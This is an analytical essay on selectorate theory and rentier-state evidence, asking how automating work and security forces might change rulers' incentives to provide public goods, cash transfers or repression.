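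Melnick and colleagues report effect sizes for the new index from a study of 165 countries. They compare each country with itself in other years, which is better than comparing countries as different as Sweden and Sudan, and they control for income, growth, population, natural resources and the leader's time in office. Their benchmark is a rise in W from 0.4 to 0.8, which moves a country from the lowest quarter of the data to about the highest third.

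A rise of that size is associated with a moderate increase of about two-fifths of a standard deviation in public goods and a moderate fall of a quarter of a standard deviation in the private share of rewards. It is also associated with a very large increase of 1.2 standard deviations in freedom of assembly.

The result for freedom of assembly is also the hardest to interpret. A country earns a high W partly by leaving opposition parties alone, and a government that does so will usually let people hold meetings as well. V-Dem's experts rate both. Melnick and colleagues add freedom of assembly, public goods and private rewards together to get a measure of total rewards, and the published coefficients imply that freedom of assembly accounts for about four-fifths of W's effect on that total. (This is a calculation from their results, not a figure they report.)

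Melnick and colleagues measure public goods by how equally people of different political loyalties can use public services. They acknowledge that a government that gave everybody the same bad clinic would score well. They are also wary of spending figures, because money for schools may go to absent teachers or to scholarships abroad for the children of the elite. Governments with the smallest coalitions are also the most likely not to report these figures.

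Following a country over time doesn't establish causation either. In their study of threats to leaders, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that rulers tend to widen their coalitions when the risk of revolution is high and shrink them when the risk of a coup is high. The estimated risk predicts these changes at least as well as actual revolts and coups do. A ruler who fears revolution might therefore legalise opposition parties and build hospitals in the same year. Coalition size and public goods would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

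All three of these recent studies come from people who built the theory, and they use an index that two of those people designed. Their involvement is no reason to dismiss the results, but it means the 2022 index has not had the kind of hostile re-examination that Clarke and Stone gave the first one.

### Leopold's rubber and Soviet schools

Bueno de Mesquita's favourite example is Leopold II, who ruled Belgium far more mildly than the Congo, but almost everything apart from the king differed between the two. The Congo was a conquered territory thousands of miles away, where Belgian newspapers and courts had little reach and European officials held the people in contempt. With only two places to compare, nobody can say how much of the difference in his rule came from the size of the coalition.

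The timing in Belgium also fits the theory poorly. Parliament restricted child labour in 1889, when only about 2 percent of Belgians could vote, and the electorate didn't grow roughly tenfold until the 1890s. The deadly riots and strikes of 1886 in the industrial south explain the law at least as well as the votes of a small, wealthy electorate do.

The Congo also shows that a ruler can need people's work without looking after them. Leopold badly needed Congolese labour because nobody else could collect the rubber. But the work required no schooling, and his agents could force people to do it by taking hostages.

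The Soviet Union is the obvious counterexample to the theory because it had a tiny leadership and very broad public services. According to its censuses, literacy among people aged 9 to 49 rose from 57 percent in 1926 to 87 percent in 1939. The 1939 figure may be too high, since Stalin's government had suppressed the 1937 census and arrested the people who ran it. Still, the Soviet state undoubtedly taught tens of millions of people to read.

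The state's need for capable workers and soldiers may explain both the schools and the health care. But Communist ideology and competition with the West could also explain them, and evidence from a single country can't separate the three. The need for workers also didn't keep services good. Life expectancy for Soviet men fell between the mid-1960s and the early 1980s, even though factories were short of labour. In the mid-1970s the government stopped publishing infant mortality figures, which is the kind of gap in the data that Melnick and colleagues worry about.

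The contrast between the Congo and the Soviet Union suggests that the type of work matters. Rulers have a reason to educate people whose work takes skill and is hard to supervise. They can force people to do simple, easily checked work, and may find force cheaper than keeping those workers healthy. Automation that left outsiders with only simple jobs could therefore harm them before it made their work unnecessary.

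### Countries that all needed their workers

If North Korea's ruler really depended on seven or eight people, the data already include coalitions far smaller than 3,000. They don't include a ruler who needs few supporters and also has little use for everyone else's labour. Oil states come closest, but even they employ large numbers of people, many of them foreigners.

The findings on health and literacy held up best under Clarke and Stone's correction, but they are the hardest to apply to a ruler who relies on AI. The corrected gap in life expectancy between the smallest and largest coalitions was 2.7 years. If machines replaced workers and soldiers, rulers with the smallest coalitions would have less reason to keep people healthy, while governments that answered to millions of voters would still have to, so the gap would probably widen.

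Much cheaper medical care could narrow the gap again. So the 2.7 years and the 13 points of illiteracy are useless as forecasts for an automated country, even if they are accurate for the countries in the sample.

Clarke and Stone found no clear growth benefit from having a large coalition, but their finding that losing one slows growth held up after their correction. By their coefficients, a country that fell from the top of the index to the bottom would grow about 3 percentage points a year more slowly around the time of the change. One that rose from the bottom to the top would grow only about half a point faster, which could be chance. They point out that selectorate theory makes no prediction about this, so the result doesn't count for or against the theory.

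At present, a ruler who shrinks her coalition can expect to lose revenue, perhaps because investors leave, skilled people emigrate and officials stop cooperating. All three would do less harm to an economy that ran on machines under her control. Historical losses would then overstate what she stood to lose, and one of the practical reasons for leaving democratic institutions alone would be weaker.

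Payments to supporters don't depend on anyone else's labour, so a link between small coalitions and large private rewards should survive automation, if it exists. But the evidence for it is already thin, and the usual measures would become less reliable. Corruption surveys pick up bribes to police officers and customs clerks. If AI systems replaced those officials, petty bribery might almost disappear, and the country's rating could improve while the ruler was paying 3,000 people $34 million each.

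The link between coalition size and civil liberties is the one most likely to hold in an automated country. An index that gives higher scores for independent election authorities and free opposition parties will still predict freedom of assembly there, because these things go together whatever the economy looks like. But that correlation doesn't show whether such institutions would last once the government no longer needed its citizens' work.

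## Revolt, and revenue that needs no workers

In the calculations so far, a ruler with 3,000 supporters could leave 300 million other people with almost nothing, because none of them could put a rival in office. But outsiders can still overthrow a ruler by rebelling together, and many rulers have spent money to prevent that.

In 2009 Bueno de Mesquita and Smith added revolt to selectorate theory. In the extended model, the ruler faces two opponents in every period. One is the rival from the original theory, who wants her job under the existing rules. The other is a revolutionary, who promises a democracy in which a ruler needs the support of half the population. The current ruler has to keep her supporters loyal and keep everyone else from joining the revolutionary.

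### When people rebel

People who rebel pay a cost, k, whether they win or lose. Let ρ be the chance that a revolt succeeds, and G the welfare they would gain from success, compared with going on as they are. They stay at home as long as

ρ(x) · G(x) ≤ k

where x is the quantity of public goods. (This is a shortened form of the published condition.) Public goods affect the two terms in opposite ways. They make life under the ruler better, so people have less to gain from a revolt. But a free press, freedom of assembly and open government also help people organise, so a revolt is more likely to succeed.

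Rulers are therefore safest if they provide either very few public goods or a great many. In a worked example by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, a ruler with fewer than 39 supporters provides so few public goods that people can't organise, while one with more than 662 provides so many that people don't want to rebel. In between, the level of public goods that suits her supporters best would cause a revolt, so she has to change it. She does better by providing less if she has fewer than 494 supporters, and more otherwise. The country is invented, so these numbers can't be compared directly with 3,000 supporters among 300 million people.

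Cutting public goods also lowers the total price of loyalty, as in the earlier calculations, even though supporters then want more private rewards. Expanding public goods raises the price and can lead to democracy. A ruler who buys off the population must provide public goods for outsiders and private rewards for her supporters. If she enlarges the coalition, her supporters also want mostly public goods, so the same spending satisfies both groups.

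### Why the source of revenue matters

Roads, telephones and newspapers are useful for business as well as for protest. In the 2009 model, the government's revenue is

F + N · τ · y(x)

where F is worker-free revenue, N is the number of residents, τ is the tax rate and y(x) is what each resident produces with x public goods. A ruler who cuts x loses tax revenue and keeps all of F. If she lives on taxes, suppressing the press and public meetings reduces the money she needs for her supporters, so she is more likely to buy off the population. If she lives on oil, foreign aid or automated industry, suppression costs her little.

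Revenue that needs no workers also gives people more reason to rebel, because they get almost none of it in a small-coalition country but would get a share under a democracy. The ruler then has to cut public goods even further to keep them from organising.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite the political scientist Nicolas van de Walle, who suggests that Benin and Zambia became more democratic partly because international lenders withdrew their support during a crisis. French aid, by contrast, helped the governments of Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire survive without reform.

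### What the tests found

In the 2009 article, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used data on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. They counted a country as threatened if demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions had become more common over five years. In threatened countries with the smallest coalitions, oil exports or aid worth 10 percent of national income were followed by a fall of about a fifth of a standard deviation in the public goods that help people organise. Oil and aid made no clear difference in threatened countries with the largest coalitions.

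The theory also predicts that revenue needing no workers will have no such effect where revolt isn't a threat. But oil's estimated effect was at least as large in countries where unrest was declining, so oil may be associated with fewer freedoms for some reason other than fear of revolt. The measures of threat and freedom also overlap, since general strikes count as a sign of both threat and freedom to assemble.

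In a second study, *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* (2010), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith examined what keeps individual rulers in office. The working-paper version estimates a ruler's risk of losing power at each point in her tenure. The estimates allow for her age, the country's income and growth, the sizes of the coalition and selectorate, and changes in unrest over three years.

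| What changes | Risk of removal with the smallest coalition | With the largest coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Unrest rises by one standard deviation | 20 to 30 percent higher | No clear effect |
| Non-tax revenue rises by 10 percent of national income | About half as high | No clear effect |
| Oil exports rise by 10 percent of national income | About 20 percent lower | No clear effect |

The result for non-tax revenue is large, but the measure is rough. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe the measure as total government spending minus tax revenue, which would include borrowed money. The oil result is weaker, meeting only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance. When they added foreign aid to the analysis, neither oil nor aid had a clear effect.

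They also looked at how coalitions changed over the following three years. In countries with the smallest coalitions and no oil, rising unrest tended to come before a wider coalition. This effect disappears once oil exports reach about 6 percent of national income (calculated here from the published coefficients), and above that level unrest tends to come before a narrower coalition. The oil pattern holds when each country is compared with itself over time. It doesn't appear with non-tax revenue, although that is arguably the closer match for taxes on automated industry.

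Rulers try to prevent the revolts they can foresee, so the revolts in the data are mostly those that surprised them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith therefore studied earthquakes, which no ruler can foresee. In countries with the smallest coalitions, a serious earthquake raised unrest by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A one-step improvement on a three-step scale of press freedom was associated with a slightly larger rise in unrest, which gives a dictator good reason to censor the press.

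In later work, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add that when a revolt threatens, a ruler's supporters can defend her, join the uprising in the hope of keeping their privileges, or remove her themselves before the crowd does. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that political institutions are especially unstable when a ruler fears both a revolt and a coup and has to guess which is the greater danger.

### Oil states

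Oil states are the closest measured case to a government funded by automated industry. In the 1970s and 1980s, the scholars Hossein Mahdavy and Hazem Beblawi described them as "rentier states", which are funded by payments from abroad. In Beblawi's definition, only a few people produce the wealth, and everyone else distributes or spends it. Both scholars argued that governments are less accountable to their citizens when they don't have to tax them.

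Most of the evidence supports the political half of this argument. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reports that no country with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become a democracy since 1960. Ross also cites a statistical summary of 29 studies that found a robust negative effect of oil on democracy. The evidence that oil helps existing dictatorships survive is stronger than the evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships, which is somewhat reassuring for a rich democracy that automates its economy.

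The evidence that oil strengthens dictatorship is inconclusive. The effect seems to have appeared only after the 1970s, and nobody has established why it occurs. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to strengthen dictatorship.

Ross also criticises the common practice of measuring oil wealth as exports divided by national income. Poor countries export more of their oil because they can't afford to use it. The United States, for example, produces more oil per person than Nigeria but exports less. The measure can therefore make oil look harmful when the real problem is poverty. The 2010 study of rulers' survival used a measure of this kind but controlled for income.

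The Gulf monarchies are a difficult case for the rentier argument. *Position*, the paper in favour of taxing AI output, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states where most citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have long given citizens free schooling and health care, and many public jobs.

Cammett, Diwan and Leber (2019) argue in *Is Oil Wealth Good or Bad for Private Sector Development?* that rulers share oil money among groups in proportion to the threat each group poses. In countries with a lot of oil per person, such as Qatar, citizens are well off and would risk a lot by rebelling, so the ruler can let private businesses grow. In countries with less oil per person, such as Algeria and Iraq, people have less to lose and a rich businessman might pay for an uprising, so the ruler keeps business weak.

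The evidence for this is mostly descriptive, and Cammett and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted their mathematical model to produce the result they expected. They also think people could believe that some rulers would share oil money because those rulers had made bargains with important groups before finding oil.

The Gulf states show that a government may support people whose work it hardly needs. Citizens are about a tenth of Qatar's population. Foreigners do most of the work, including nearly all the manual labour, and receive little of the oil money. The government can deport them if they cause trouble, which it can't do to citizens. That fits the idea that people get a share because they could be dangerous, although ties of family and nationality could explain it equally well.

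Income per person matters too. Qatar's oil and gas income was more than $30,000 per person in 2014, according to Cammett and colleagues. To match that, a ruler with 300 million people would need $9 trillion a year, nine times the revenue in the earlier examples.

### What an oil state still needs

Oil revenue always depends on some workers. In the autumn of 1978, Iranian oil workers joined the strikes against the Shah, and production fell from almost 6 million barrels a day to well under a million by late December. In February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, and the government collapsed the same day. The Shah needed a few tens of thousands of workers to produce his enormous oil revenue and several hundred thousand soldiers to defend him.

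Soldiers and police do not always desert. In Belarus in August 2020, huge crowds protested against a rigged election and workers at several state factories went on strike. The security forces kept obeying Alexander Lukashenko, Russia promised him a loan of $1.5 billion, and he stayed in power.

A ruler with automated industry and automated forces would depend on far fewer people than the Shah did. Bahrain's rulers have long limited their dependence on their own citizens by hiring many of their police from countries such as Pakistan, Jordan and Yemen. These recruits have fewer ties to the people they may have to arrest. In February 2011 the king promised every family 1,000 dinars, about $2,650, a few days before planned demonstrations. The protests went ahead, and a month later his forces crushed them with help from Saudi and Emirati troops.

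### Transfers or repression

The Bahraini king tried both money and force, and a ruler who cared only about cost would compare the cost of each. Suppose a country has 300 million people and government revenue of $1 trillion a year, and a successful revolt would divide that revenue equally. Each person would get $3,333 a year, an income worth about $33,000 today at the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier. Suppose also that a revolt has a 10 percent chance of success, and that the danger of joining it is as bad as losing $2,500.

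The expected gain is about $3,300, so people rebel. The ruler can prevent this by paying everyone $833 a year, which costs $250 billion, or by reducing a revolt's chance of success to 7.5 percent. Suppose the second option takes 3 million police officers and soldiers at $30,000 each, or $90 billion a year, and restrictions on travel, meetings and the press that cut people's taxable output by a fifth. Which option is cheaper depends on where her revenue comes from. All these figures are illustrative and don't come from published findings.

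| Source of the $1 trillion | Cost of transfers | Cost of repression |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on people's work | $250 billion | $290 billion |
| Half work, half machines | $250 billion | $190 billion |
| Machines only | $250 billion | $90 billion |
| Machines only, with robot police at a tenth of the cost | $250 billion | $9 billion |

With these numbers, transfers are cheaper only if more than 80 percent of revenue comes from people's work. The table leaves out the risk that 3 million armed people might change sides, which would raise the cost of human police. It also treats people as if they decided together whether to revolt. Each person might instead hope that others would take the risk, so revolts should be rarer than this calculation implies.

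Automation could also make transfers cheaper. If machines produced food, housing and medicine for a tenth of today's cost, the ruler could provide what $833 buys now for about $25 billion a year. If that were enough to keep people content, both transfers and repression would cost her less than 3 percent of revenue, and even a modest dislike of violence might lead her to choose transfers.

However, people may compare what they have with what they could take. If everything became ten times cheaper, an equal share of the revenue would also buy ten times as much. With proportional values and the same danger in rebelling, the ruler would have to pay out about $925 billion a year to prevent a revolt, or reduce its chance of success below 1 percent. Greater wealth makes it easier to feed everyone but also makes the state more rewarding to seize. The cheap outcome therefore depends on people caring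 much less about money once they are comfortable, as Cammett and colleagues' account of the Gulf suggests they might.

A ruler also has reason to pay people and censor the press at the same time, because cash makes people better off without helping them organise the way a free newspaper would. Otto von Bismarck did something similar in Germany. He banned socialist meetings and newspapers in 1878, then introduced sickness, accident and old-age insurance for workers in the 1880s.

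### What outsiders might keep

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a worst case in which outsiders lose almost everything. Carvalho argues that with capable AI and humanoid robots, elites would no longer need a large population for production or war, so they would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic.

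Carvalho's own history suggests that dependence on workers wasn't the only motive for those reforms, since he says advanced economies built their welfare states to hold off socialist revolutions. If so, a ruler who no longer needed workers might still want to pay them as long as they could overthrow her. Carvalho's worst case therefore requires automating the police and army as well as the factories.

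Rich owners might also want outsiders to have money because they want customers. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, models an economy where people buy necessities first and add luxuries as their income rises. Companies use mass production only if enough people can afford the product. In the model, when AI replaces all skilled workers, the middle class disappears and the companies that sold to it lose their market.

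The owners of these companies, whom Saint-Paul calls oligarchs, control policy in the model. They can tax their own profits to pay for a basic income, or restrict AI to preserve skilled jobs. Luxury producers may want one of these policies, but producers of necessities can sell to everybody anyway, so they prefer AI with little redistribution.

Suppose each person in an economy that uses AI earns $100 from unskilled work and spends it on 100 products. Each product sells for $1 and costs 50 cents to make, so the owners make $50 per person. A 40 percent tax on profits, paid out as a basic income, raises each person's income to $125, enough to buy 25 more products. The maker of the 110th product now earns 30 cents per customer after tax instead of nothing, but the makers of the first 100 each earn 20 cents less per customer. Total profit after tax falls from $50 to $37.50 per person.

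By Saint-Paul's equations, any such tax lowers the owners' total profit, because they get back only part of the money they give their customers. When owners lobby by offering politicians rewards, the producers of necessities can therefore outbid the others and prevent any redistribution. Luxury producers get the basic income they want only if one of them, or someone who shares their interests, has the final say.

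A ruler who controlled automated industry would need customers even less. In Saint-Paul's model, people still earn wages from unskilled work, so they have money to spend. If machines did that work too, the ruler could have them build whatever she and her supporters wanted, and she would lose nothing when outsiders stopped buying things.

*Position* proposes that governments tax the sale of AI services before outsiders lose their influence. Companies usually bill for these services by the token, a small unit of text. At a rate of 10 percent, a company would pay the government 10 cents for every $1 it billed. Data centre operators would help check the token count. Each country would tax the services used there, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue.

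Acting early makes sense, but the tax would not solve the incentive problem and might make it worse. It would give the government revenue that doesn't depend on workers, which *Position* blames for the neglect of citizens in oil states. A later ruler could also keep the tax but stop spending the revenue on the public. And because the tax would apply only to final consumers, not businesses, it would raise less if people lost their wages and bought fewer AI services.

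Alaska has tried to give citizens a direct claim on revenue that needs no workers. It has saved part of its oil income in a fund since the 1970s and paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's highest court upheld his decision. Alaskans still get a dividend, probably because they can vote against politicians who threaten it.

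### People who neither work nor rule

States already support many people who will never work and have no political influence. A child with a severe disability, for example, may need care that costs far more than the child will ever pay in tax. If governments look after such people now, perhaps they would also look after everyone else once nobody had to work.

In a democracy, votes explain part of this support. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and most people expect to be old one day. But dictatorships pay pensions too. China pays well over 100 million older people, most of them rural, an average of a little over 200 yuan (about $30) a month. Retired urban employees get more than ten times as much. Some of the gap reflects what they paid in, but the gap also fits Cammett and colleagues' idea that groups receive benefits in proportion to the trouble they could cause.

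Family ties also matter, because workers, soldiers and voters object when the state harms their parents or children. In 1940 and 1941 the Nazi government killed about 70,000 disabled people in gas chambers, partly because it regarded them as a useless expense. Hitler stopped the gassing in August 1941, after relatives had protested and the Catholic bishop Clemens August von Galen had condemned the killings in a sermon. Germany was at war and needed the families' loyalty. Even so, doctors went on killing patients in less visible ways until 1945.

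This protection depends on how many people the ruler needs. If each of 3,000 supporters insisted on good treatment for 20 relatives, they would protect 60,000 people, or one person in 5,000 in a country of 300 million.

Moral conviction doesn't depend on people's usefulness. Foreign aid gives a rough idea of how much people will give out of conviction, since the recipients usually can't vote in the donor country, pay no taxes there and are unlikely to overthrow its government. In 2024 the rich donor countries gave about a third of 1 percent of their national income, and some of that served their own interests. The same share of $1 trillion, divided among 300 million people, would give each about $11 a year. A ruler might well care more about her own citizens than voters care about foreigners. If automation multiplied her revenue a hundredfold, even this share would give each person $1,100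 a year.
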